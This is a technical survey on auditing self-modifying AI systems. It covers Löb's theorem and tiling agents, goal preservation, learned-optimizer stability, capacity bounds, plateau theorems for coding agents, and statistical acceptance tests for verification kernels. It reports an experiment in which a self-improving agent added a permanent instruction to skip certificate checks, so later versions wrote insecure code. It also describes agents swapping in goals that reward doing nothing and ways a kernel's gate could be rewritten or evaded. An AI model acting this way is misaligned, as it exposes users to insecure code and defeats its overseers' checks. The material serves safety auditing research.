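A harder problem arises when the rewrite replaces the part of the system that checks proofs. Schmidhuber considers whether a useful first change might open the way to destructive later ones, and answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes that depend on it. If the first change installs a new proof searcher, the machine must reason about rewrites that the new searcher will later accept. Löb's theorem blocks the natural argument that these rewrites will be good because the new searcher will have proved them good.

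Let T be a theory, meaning a list of axioms and inference rules, that includes basic arithmetic. Write □A for "T proves A". This is itself a statement about numbers, because one can encode proofs as numbers. T is sound if □A → A holds for every statement A, so that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if it can prove A itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add "not A" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "not □A", which means that T does not prove A. It can also prove that if T does not prove A, then adding "not A" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is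 inconsistent. Since "not A" contradicts T, T proves A.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for self-modification. They study *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose a system M₁ acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. M₁ is considering replacing itself with M₂, which is faster but follows the same rule.

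1. To install M₂, M₁ must prove in T that everything M₂ does will be safe.
2. M₁ cannot work out all of M₂'s actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need M₂.
3. M₁ can read M₂'s code and prove: if M₂ takes action a, then □Safe(a).
4. What M₁ needs is: if M₂ takes action a, then Safe(a).
5. Getting from line 3 to line 4 requires □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a that M₂ might take.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.
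7. So M₁ must either check the actions one by one or reject M₂.

M₁ rejects a successor that uses the same theory and rule as M₁, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. In their 2015 review of this work, Fallenstein and Soares emphasize the second step, which they call the Vingean principle. An agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart.

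Adding the missing assumption to T as an axiom would not help, because a theory that proves its own soundness in full proves everything. Suppose the bug-repairing agent's kernel accepts a version only if T proves that the version stays inside the project folder, and someone changes T so that it proves its own soundness. Version 7 deletes the user's photographs. Let A be the false statement "version 7 stays inside the project folder". The changed T proves □A → A, as it does for every statement. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves A, and the kernel accepts version 7. The kernel would accept any other version for the same reason.

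A more modest patch lets M₁ do anything with a proof of □A that it could do with a proof of A. M₁ could then act on knowing that a proof of A exists, even if that proof is too long to write out. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that this patch is too weak. M₁ might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that T proves A(n) for each number n, but not be able to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

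His example of the second failure takes A(n) to be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". For each n, either A(n) is true and a finite calculation confirms it, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that every A(n) is provable. But "A(n) for all n" states that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. A self-modifying system could similarly prove that each future round of changes is provably safe, and still have no proof that all the rounds are safe.

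The obstacle limits what a system can conclude about its own theory, but a human auditor who believes that T is sound can reason in a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. In that theory, the step from line 3 to line 4 is valid. The stronger theory cannot prove its own soundness either, but mathematicians have relied on ordinary arithmetic for so long that this gap is unlikely to be the weakest point of an audit.

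M₁ could also prove a weaker theorem. If a new proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one and only runs faster, M₁ can prove that from the code of the two checkers. This guarantees that the set of accepted proofs has not changed, without any claim that what the checkers accept is true.

### Proposed repairs and what they give up

One repair is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₖ₊₁ consist of Tₖ together with the assumption that whatever Tₖ proves is true. A system that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one in T₈, and so on. After ten replacements the system reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Starting at a higher level allows more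 replacements, but the sequence still ends. This is true even if the starting level is infinite, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) stops after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

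Weaver's repair introduces a new predicate, "A is assertible", meaning roughly that a perfect rational justification for A exists. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. With that restriction, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without contradiction. He then adds a rule that "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. If the system proves "A or □A", it can now conclude that A is assertible in either case, and act. The repair also handles the example with all numbers n.

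This approach does not establish that A is true. People have to decide from outside the system that assertibility is a good enough reason to act, and that decision is safe only if the underlying theory is sound. Weaver illustrates the danger with ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but the system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

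The rule covers an assistant that proves theorems for M₁, but not a successor that acts on its own authority. For that case, Weaver has M₁ act when it can prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"). M₂ needs κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and the same relation holds between each machine and the next in an endless line of successors. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so none satisfy all these equations at once, and Weaver leaves the κ's without definite values. The equations still never produce a contradiction, because any finite number of them has a solution. M₁ can therefore license M₂, but the standard of evidence it uses cannot be stated as a number.

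Fallenstein and Kumar took a more practical route in 2015 and implemented the principle "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). Their software builds a mathematical model of HOL inside HOL and shows that A means the same inside the model as outside it. Everything provable in HOL is true in the model, so if A is provable, A follows. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because they assume that a very large infinite set exists, which HOL alone cannot prove. They also describe an extension for systems that replace themselves, but it assumes an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Users of the software therefore have to trust assumptions stronger than HOL in order to trust HOL's proofs.

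Fallenstein and Soares discuss a paradox that counts against simply granting more trust as a better repair. An agent must make sure that someone presses a button, today or on any later day. If it fully trusts its successors, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will, so it can leave the button alone today. Each later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A self-modifying agent could postpone a security fix forever by the same reasoning.

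The simplest repair is also the most useful for a kernel audit. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems for the original agent, and he notes that for a self-modifying machine this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A fixed kernel imposes this restriction. The improver can change freely because the kernel rechecks every proof instead of relying on the improver's reasoning. The obstacle returns only when a rewrite is allowed to replace the kernel, or when the kernel accepts another program's claim that a proof exists. An auditor should check the code for both possibilities.

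### When an agent would preserve its own goals

Decision theorists ask what an agent would choose to change about itself, whether or not it can prove anything. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues analysed three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own goals. Suppose an agent wants to repair bugs and expects to repair 60, but could replace this goal with one that awards 100 points for doing nothing.

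A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, so it expects 100 points and makes the change. An *ignorant* agent uses its current goals but ignores the effect of the change on its later actions, so it still expects 60 repairs and may make the change by accident. A *realistic* agent uses its current goals and predicts that its changed self will stop repairing bugs. It prefers 60 repairs to none, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents.

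"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's current goals. If the designers specified the wrong goal, the result implies the agent will keep it. The result also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational.

In 2020 Tětek and colleagues dropped that assumption. They considered agents that sometimes choose slightly suboptimal actions, agents whose goals differ slightly from human values, agents with an inaccurate model of the environment, and agents that discount the future at the wrong rate. The resulting misalignment can grow exponentially over time for the first kind of agent, but does not grow for the other three.

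Suppose a self-modifying agent values each round at 0.9 times the round before, and its choices can fall short of the best by up to 1 unit of value as judged today. A loss of 8.2 units in round 20 counts as only 8.2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1 unit today, so the agent might accept a change that causes it. For round 40, it might accept a loss of about 68 units. An agent that cannot modify itself would choose again in round 20 and refuse so large a loss, but the self-modifying agent has already replaced the part of itself that would have refused. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the whole sequence of decisions is nearly optimal just because each decision is.

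A third approach replaces proof with probability. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow this up with sketches of tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in.

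The easiest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in one calculation. It assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so any policy that involves self-modification has the same utility as a policy that behaves the same way without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent can plan every response at once, and because the agent in the theorem never has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

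An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it presses green on the other occasion with probability q, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to press green.

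The theorem for this kind of agent must assume that such failures do not occur. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with weaker ones. A related problem affects results that use reflective oracles, which are idealized devices for reasoning about other agents. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for further work on tiling, argues that these results do not satisfy the Vingean principle, because they do not explain how to trust an agent without reasoning about its future actions in detail. It points instead to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before the calculation is finished.

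### Assumptions that learning systems break

The Gödel machine's target theorem needs a utility function written down where the kernel can read it, and axioms for how the environment responds to the system. A language model has no such function, and nobody has axioms for how users, websites or software libraries will respond to what the model does. An auditor can learn the exact values of the weights but still has no practical way to prove what a large model will do after someone adds a sentence to its prompt.

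The results in decision theory also assume that self-modifications are precise and reliable. In the formal model of Demski and colleagues, each modification sets a definite list of responses and is certain to work. A training step, by contrast, shifts many weights slightly and can change the response to almost any input, including inputs nobody meant to affect. The trained system also makes ordinary mistakes, so it fails the rationality condition of Everitt and colleagues. Tětek and colleagues found suboptimal choices to be the most dangerous kind of imperfection.

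A change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They cite an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which an agent can edit its own improver. Some of the training tasks used websites with self-signed certificates, which the usual security check rejects, so the improver added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

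A kernel that required proofs would have prevented this failure only if someone had included certificate checks in the specification. Neither Löb's theorem nor Rice's theorem was involved.

Proof remains practical for changes whose correctness does not depend on the model. If the improver rewrites the file-search tool to run faster, it can supply a proof that the new tool returns the same files as the old one, and a fixed kernel can check that proof. There is no such proof that a change to the prompt or the weights makes the new version better, so an auditor has to look for weaker guarantees, such as a bound on how far a learning process can drift.

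## Mathematical conditions for stable meta-learning

The simplest bounds on drift concern gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss (a measure of the network's error), in proportion to its steepness. In the simplest case, one inequality determines whether the steps converge, and an outer loop that tunes the step size can violate it.

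### The step-size condition

Suppose a learner has a single weight, x is its distance from the best value, and the loss is ½hx². The number h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. The slope is hx, so a step of size s produces

x_new = x − s·hx = (1 − sh)·x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − sh. The error shrinks only if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < sh < 2.

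With h = 10 and s = 0.15, the factor is −0.5. An error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and so on towards zero. If an outer loop raises s to 0.25, the factor becomes −1.5, and an error of 1 grows to about 58 in ten steps.

Good evidence might have supported the outer loop's change. On a task with curvature 4, a step size of 0.25 removes the whole error in one step. A system that tunes s on such tasks will settle on 0.25 and pass every test on similar tasks. It will then diverge on the first task with curvature 10, because the step size it learned does not generalize to that curvature.

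With several weights, the curvature differs by direction, and the steepest direction limits the step size s. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, then at s = 0.15 the error halves at every step in the steep direction but takes 46 steps to halve in the shallow one. A larger s speeds up convergence in the shallow direction, but the steep direction stops converging when s reaches 0.2. An outer loop that rewards speed therefore tends to push the step size towards that limit.

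### The spectral radius

Most learners carry more from step to step than their weights, such as a running average of past slopes. Let z stand for everything the learner carries and F for its update, so that zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ). Near a point where the update changes nothing, a small error e evolves as

eₜ₊₁ ≈ J·eₜ,

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each output of F responds to each input. The spectral radius of J is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth factor of the error. If it is below 1, the learner recovers from any sufficiently small disturbance. If it is above 1, almost every small disturbance grows. For plain gradient descent the eigenvalues are 1 − sh, with one value of h for each direction, so this condition generalizes the one for the step size.

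A spectral radius below 1 still allows large temporary errors. For example, suppose a learner has two numbers, a and b, and each update replaces a with 0.5a + 100b and b with 0.5b. The update has a spectral radius of 0.5, but an error of 1 in b causes an error of 100 in a at the next step, before both errors fade.

Stability is harder to establish in a self-modifying system because the update itself changes. Suppose the error has two components, a and b. Update A replaces a with 0.5a + 2b and b with 0.5b, and update B does the same with a and b swapped. Each update has a spectral radius of 0.5, so it converges when repeated, but a system that alternates between them multiplies its error by about 4.5 every two steps. A kernel that examines each new learning procedure separately would therefore accept both updates, even though the resulting system can diverge.

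If the kernel requires every update to shrink the error by at least a constant factor, measured with the same distance each time, then any sequence of updates that share a fixed point converges. This requirement is stricter than necessary, but no general method can check the exact condition. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether all products formed from them stay bounded.

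### What an auditor can check

For linear regression, an auditor needs to check the step-size condition just once, because the curvature depends only on the training inputs. The kernel can compute the largest curvature, h_max, and reject any step size of 2/h_max or more.

In a deep network, the curvature changes whenever the weights change. The curvature matrix for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, but software can estimate the largest curvature without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by it. This estimate holds only for the current weights and data. Some directions have negative curvature, and there the factor 1 − sh, where s is the step size and h is the curvature, exceeds 1 for every positive step size, so two nearly identical runs move apart.

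Training can still succeed when the local condition is violated. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on their whole dataset at each step, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/s, where s is the step size, and stays near it while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. An auditor can use the local estimate as a warning sign, but it would be a poor acceptance rule.

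Even the local check is unavailable for the bug-repairing agent, because its outer loop changes text and code, and the agent's behaviour has no derivative with respect to a sentence in its prompt. An auditor can still set limits on quantities such as running cost and the number of attempts per bug.

### Learned optimizers

In ordinary training, people choose the formula that updates the model's weights. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small neural network that takes the gradient of the loss and some running averages as input and outputs the change in each weight. An inner loop trains a model with this optimizer, and an outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own weights to lower the model's final loss.

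To train an optimizer by gradient descent, the outer loop has to work out how a small change in the optimizer affects the loss after, say, 100 inner steps. The effect of a change at the first step is multiplied by the Jacobians of the 99 steps that follow. If each step multiplies the effect by 1.1, the total factor is about 12,500, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, the factor is about 0.00003. The outer loop's gradient is therefore either enormous or almost zero. Cutting the calculation off after ten or twenty steps keeps the numbers manageable, but it favours optimizers that make fast early progress and then fail.

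Metz and colleagues described both problems in 2019. To address them, they smoothed the outer loss by averaging it over small random changes to the optimizer, and combined two estimates of its slope, giving more weight to the less noisy one. Their learned optimizer trained small image networks faster than tuned standard methods on the kind of task they had trained it for.

A learned optimizer can train successfully and still be unstable on unfamiliar tasks. In 2022 Harrison and colleagues analysed this instability on a noisy quadratic loss, using the eigenvalues of the training process as above. They then had the learned network add a correction to a standard hand-designed step, and rescaled its output to keep the correction from becoming too large. These changes made the optimizer more stable on networks unlike those it had trained on.

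More recent work has greatly reduced the computation needed to train learned optimizers. VeLO, a general-purpose optimizer from 2022, took about 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. In 2025 Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo, which they trained in 24 GPU-hours, and reported that it outperformed tuned standard optimizers on varied tasks outside its training set. These experiments do not guarantee that Celo will be stable on a new network.

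A fixed safeguard can guarantee convergence for simpler problems. In 2020 Heaton and colleagues studied convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Their program tries the learned step, keeps it only if it passes a test of progress, and otherwise takes a step from a standard method known to converge. The convergence proof relies on the test and the standard method, so it holds however bad the learned steps are. The safeguard plays the role of a kernel, and an auditor could verify it by reading a few lines of code.

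### Capacity of the reachable set

A learner can converge and still do badly on new data. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first published in October 2025, three researchers at Columbia University ask when an agent that changes its own learning process keeps its statistical guarantees. Their agent can modify five things:

- its learning algorithm, including step sizes and stopping rules
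- its representation, such as the features or stored documents it draws on
- its architecture, meaning how information flows between its parts
- its substrate, the machine and memory it runs on
- its metacognition, the rule by which it selects and approves changes.

The agent makes a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a score it computes from limited data. This is a short-sighted version of the Gödel machine's rule, which also accounts for everything the machine might do later.

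The Columbia team analyses most of these changes by looking at the set of predictors each change lets the agent reach. The substrate can also matter in itself. An agent that moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory may become unable to learn even a rule of the form "answer yes above k", because it cannot store a large enough k.

The team measures the capacity of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above k" have capacity 1, because they can give a single number either label, but none of them labels 3 "yes" and 7 "no". Rules that label a number by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive there have capacity d + 1.

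Capacity limits how misleading a test can be. If a set has capacity K and an agent sees m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in the set satisfies

|error on new data − error on the m examples| ≤ c·√((K + ln(1/δ))/m),

where c is a fixed constant. The central theorem is that a guarantee of this kind, valid for every possible distribution of data, survives self-modification if and only if the union of all the sets the agent can reach has bounded capacity.

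To prove the "if" part, suppose the union has capacity K. The inequality then holds simultaneously for every predictor in the union, including the one the agent ends up with, even though the agent used the data to decide how to change itself.

For the "only if" part, if the capacity has no bound, then for any number of examples m the agent can reach a set of predictors that can label some 2m points in every possible way. If the true labels of those points are random, the agent has seen at most half of them and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of new examples wrong. The set contains a perfect predictor, but the agent has too little data to find it. Since this holds for every m, no sample size is enough for every set the agent might reach.

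An auditor has to check the union of all the versions' predictor sets, because checking each version separately can miss excess capacity. Suppose every version of an agent consists of one fixed predictor. Each version has capacity 0, but together they may include every possible predictor, and an agent that searches through them can find one that fits its test examples by luck. Parts of the paper's appendix state the condition for each set separately, but the proofs assume that one family of bounded capacity contains all the sets.

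Capacity can also grow through steps that each look reasonable. In the team's example, an agent fits polynomials and raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A limit on the degree preserves the guarantee, but without one the agent may keep raising the degree forever. The team proves that capacity grows without limit for any "reasonable" utility if the agent can always add a little capacity and fit its current data perfectly. Their definition of "reasonable" includes a bonus for capacity itself, so the proof does not cover an agent whose utility depends only on its test score. Noise in the score could still lead such an agent to keep adding capacity.

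### The two-gate rule

As a remedy, the Columbia team proposes accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The changed agent must stay inside a family whose capacity is at most K, and its error on a separate validation set must fall by more than 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between validation error and true error that the inequality allows for the family, and τ is the improvement the designer wants to guarantee.

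The rule works because validation can underestimate the old version's performance by at most ε and overestimate the new version's by at most ε. An improvement of 2ε + τ on the validation set therefore means a true improvement of at least τ. The kernel can reuse the validation set for every decision because ε bounds the error for every version in the family.

The rule also limits the number of changes. If the agent fails on 40% of tasks, the best member of the family fails on 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the kernel can accept at most (40 − 10)/2 = 15 changes. This is a form of bounded growth, but only for performance on one fixed distribution of tasks.

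The difficulty is that ε can be large. With K = 10, δ = 0.05 and the constant c set to 1, a validation set of 100 tasks gives ε = 0.36, so the kernel would require an improvement of more than 72 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the required improvement falls to about 7 points. Statistical tests that track the kernel's decisions, rather than covering the whole family in advance, can often use far fewer tasks.

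Early versions of the paper include two small simulations. In one, an agent with 150 training examples could raise the degree of its polynomials to as high as 30. Under the two-gate rule, its final test error was 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent that accepted any capacity increase that did not raise its training error. The team had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so 0.350 is about the lowest possible error.

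This is weak evidence for the capacity limit, because the team set the limit at 31. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has capacity 31, so in that case the limit would never have rejected anything, and the validation margin would explain the whole difference. The simulation also used only five random seeds.

The other simulation tested a separate theorem about agents that change only their learning algorithm. If such an agent trains by gradient descent on m examples with step sizes s₁, s₂, …, then

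expected gap between test and training error ≤ (C/m)·(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where C depends on the problem. To see why, imagine two runs whose training data differ in one example. A run picks that example with probability 1/m at each step, and only then can the data push the two runs apart, by an amount proportional to the step size. In the simulation, stopping once the step sizes added up to 2.5 kept the gap small, whereas an agent that trained for 50,000 steps had a larger and lasting gap.

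The argument is reliable for convex losses, including the one in the simulation, because small steps on the same example never push two runs further apart. In deep networks, such steps can push runs apart along directions of negative curvature. A kernel that retrains a deep network could still cap the total step size as a precaution, but the cap would not guarantee that the bound holds.

### What checking the capacity limit would take

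Bounded capacity is the clearest mathematical property that a kernel audit could check, because the kernel can enforce it without analyzing what a change does. The Columbia team suggests tracking a simple proxy for capacity, such as the number of network weights, stored documents or tools, and letting the limit grow in proportion to √m as data accumulates.

The proxy has to bound the combined capacity of everything the agent can reach. Separate limits on tools and on architecture are not enough, since a new tool may be far more powerful in a new architecture. The team says that finding a practical way to calculate such combined limits is an open problem.

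For the bug-repairing agent there is a crude solution. The model's weights are frozen, so each version of the agent is a piece of text. If the kernel limits that text to B bits, there are only about 2ᴮ versions. For a finite number of versions N, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number of test tasks that bring the error of every score within ε:

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

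For 95% confidence that every score is within five percentage points of the truth, this gives the following numbers.

| What the improver may change | Possible versions | Test bugs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a fixed list of 1,000 scaffolds | 1,000 | about 2,100 |
| One instruction of up to 200 characters | about 2¹⁶⁰⁰ | about 223,000 |
| A whole scaffold of up to 10,000 characters | about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 11 million |

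An auditor could easily verify a limit on a file's length, and L3M's theorems suggest that a developer could even prove that the kernel enforces one. The auditor would also have to confirm that the limit covers everything the agent can write to. Even if the scaffold is limited, the reachable set has no bound if the agent keeps an unlimited file of notes outside the gate or can rewrite the gate. The test bugs must also be a random sample of the bugs the agent will face, drawn independently of its training data.

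The last row of the table shows how demanding the guarantee is for a realistic agent. Training the weights would make it even more demanding, since a large model has billions of them. Yet large networks often perform well on new data even though their capacity far exceeds the number of training examples, so a system that breaks the limit will not necessarily fail. The Columbia team replies that one oversized model may generalize well, but that an agent that expands over hundreds of changes accumulates risk. That is plausible, but their theorem does not show it. The theorem shows only that no guarantee covers every possible task beyond the limit, and the agent's actual tasks may be much easier than the worst case.

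### When repeated improvement must level off

Limited capacity makes test scores trustworthy, but an auditor may also want to know how far a system can improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), by Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin of the company OnCorps, addresses this question for coding agents whose model is frozen.

Their basic theorem concerns a quality score that cannot exceed 1. If round t raises the expected score by at least ηₜ > 0, then

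η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − (the initial score).

The total gain cannot exceed the gap between the agent's starting score and the maximum, so the gains must tend to zero. If the maximum is 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 can have at most eight rounds with gains of 0.05 or more. The theorem limits the total gain but not its timing, so a large gain can still follow a long run of tiny ones.

From this they derive what they call a stationarity dichotomy: if quality has a fixed ceiling, the gains shrink to zero, whereas gains of at least some fixed amount every round eventually push quality past any ceiling. They interpret the ceiling as a property of the set of changes an agent can reach. On this interpretation, improvement levels off if the set stays the same and can continue at a steady rate only if the set keeps growing. Because the set can grow without producing steady gains, an auditor who treats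 growth as a warning sign will sometimes raise a false alarm.

They then apply the result to a system with frozen weights W and an editable scaffold C, under two assumptions:

- M1: rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, although W stays fixed.
- M2: no scaffold that the model can build will raise quality above some final ceiling V*(W), which depends on the weights.

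The system therefore eventually levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or architecture can raise this limit. Before then, the agent may still speed up. For example, it might write a script that runs each test in isolation and reuse it in later rounds. It can then check patches that it could not check before, even though its weights are unchanged. An audit that only confirms that the weights are frozen would not detect such a speed-up.

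Each proof takes a few lines. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who drafted the paper with substantial help from AI, used Lean to check the algebra and acknowledge that it cannot check M1 or M2. The result depends mostly on M2, which assumes a ceiling and so nearly assumes the conclusion. M2 also looks doubtful for an agent whose scaffold can call a stronger outside model or train a new one. Even where M2 holds, the ceiling may be too far above current performance to be reassuring.

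Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that the bounded self-improvement described by Chen and colleagues converges because the reachable set is fixed. But a capped score must level off even if the reachable set keeps growing, so levelling off does not show that the set is fixed.

They also prove that picking the best answer from several agents does not raise the ceiling above that of the best single agent. "Ceiling" here means the quality of the best single output on any task. If one agent can repair only Python bugs and another only Java bugs, choosing the better answer for each bug will still solve more bugs than either agent alone, without contradicting the theorem.

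### Data on coding agents

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for levelling off in two sets of data. For the first, they gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark of real software issues. They used two models (Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5) and three kinds of feedback between rounds. They ran each combination five times per bug, for 1,650 runs.

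They measured how much each later round improved the best score so far, where the score is the fraction of tests that pass.

| Model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, as the theorem predicts, but they could shrink for other reasons. The program stopped working on a bug once a fix passed all the tests, so solved bugs contributed zeros to the later averages, and the bugs that remained were harder. Of Sonnet's 275 runs, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49. Four rounds are also very few for judging a long-run trend.

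More importantly for a kernel audit, the agent in this experiment revised its patches but never its scaffold, so the data do not test M1, the assumption that rewriting the scaffold can extend an agent's reach.

The team also compared the 30 runs on each bug. Every round had at least one bug on which all 30 runs failed. For 23 of the 55 bugs (42%), at least half of the runs failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. All the runs used models from one company, so the result does not show whether more varied models would fail on different bugs.

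At first, their scoring program rejected 23 of the known correct patches for their original 50 bugs, mostly because of faults in their own software. They fixed the shared faults and replaced the bugs that the program could not score. The final 55 bugs may therefore be easier than the benchmark as a whole.

The second dataset covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming by the team's colleagues at OnCorps, an enterprise software company. The sessions include 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes) in 23 code repositories. About half the sessions had only one commit, so they could not show a trend. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell over the session.

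For comparison, the team examined 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools and found the same pattern. Each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the previous one in the AI-assisted sessions, and 0.86 times as much in the human ones. At these rates, the amount falls to about 35% and 55% of the original after four further commits. Programmers tend to make large changes first and polish them afterwards, so the decline is not evidence that AI agents have a fixed reachable set. The amount of changed code is also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line correction can matter more than a thousand new lines.

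A test more specific to the theory found no effect. If a stronger model can reach more, a larger share of its code might survive to the end of the session, but the share was about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Developers chose the models themselves and often used Opus for planning, so differences in the work could have hidden an effect.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that would separate the explanations, but they did not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds. The first would give the agent no tools, the second would let it run tests, the third would add code search, and the fourth would let it write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Every agent would work on the same bugs for the same number of rounds, continuing after its first success.

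For each scaffold, the researchers would record the gain per round and the share of bugs that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. This share roughly measures the reachable set. If better scaffolds leave it unchanged, M1 is false for those scaffolds, and an audit of the model alone would have missed nothing. If M1 is true, the share should level off at a higher value for each scaffold that extends the reachable set. Only the agent that writes its own tools could raise that level during a run.

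## Statistical tests for accepting a long series of changes

Most real kernels test changes because nobody can prove that a change helps. Any test can be wrong by chance, and the probability of at least one error grows as the system proposes hundreds of changes. The two-gate rule limits this risk by covering every version the system could ever reach, which can take millions of test tasks. A kernel can use far fewer tasks if it accounts only for the comparisons that its own decisions could lead to.

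### False acceptances and lucky scores

A test at the 5% level accepts a useless change, one that neither helps nor harms, at most 5% of the time. Suppose the bug-repairing agent's improver proposes 200 useless changes, and the kernel tests each one on new bugs with an error rate of exactly 5%. On average, the kernel accepts 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Slightly harmful changes pass almost as often as useless ones, and later changes build on them.

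Many kernels use no significance test and keep whichever version scores higher. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect when such a kernel stores the current version's score and no proposal changes the system's true performance. On average, the kernel accepts 4.2 of 99 proposals, and the stored score rises by 2.51 times its standard error (the typical size of its random error). For an agent that repairs 60% of bugs, the standard error on 100 bugs is about 4.9 percentage points, so its score would climb from 60% to about 72% while its true success rate stayed at 60%.

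The apparent gain comes from the kernel selecting versions that scored high by chance. The same effect occurs within a single round, where the best of eight equally good versions scores about 7 points too high on average. Both figures assume that the versions' random errors are independent. Versions that share most of their code tend to fail on the same bugs, which reduces the effect. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the kernel would accept nothing.

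### Spreading an error budget over an unlimited series

The standard remedy is to limit the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. A kernel with a total error budget α can therefore give the k-th test a share αₖ, as long as the shares add up to no more than α. For example, a budget of 5% split equally over 200 tests could give each test 0.025%.

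An unlimited series needs shares that shrink. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one choice is

αₖ = 6α / (π²k²).

Another is α/[k(k + 1)], which also adds up to α.

Smaller shares require more test data. For each task, take the new version's score minus the old one's, which lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the kernel can accept an average gain of g on n tasks if

n ≥ 2·ln(1/αₖ) / g².

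With a total budget of 5% and an observed gain of 10 percentage points, this gives the following numbers.

| Test number k | Share of the error budget | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | about 700 |
| 10 | 0.03% | about 1,620 |
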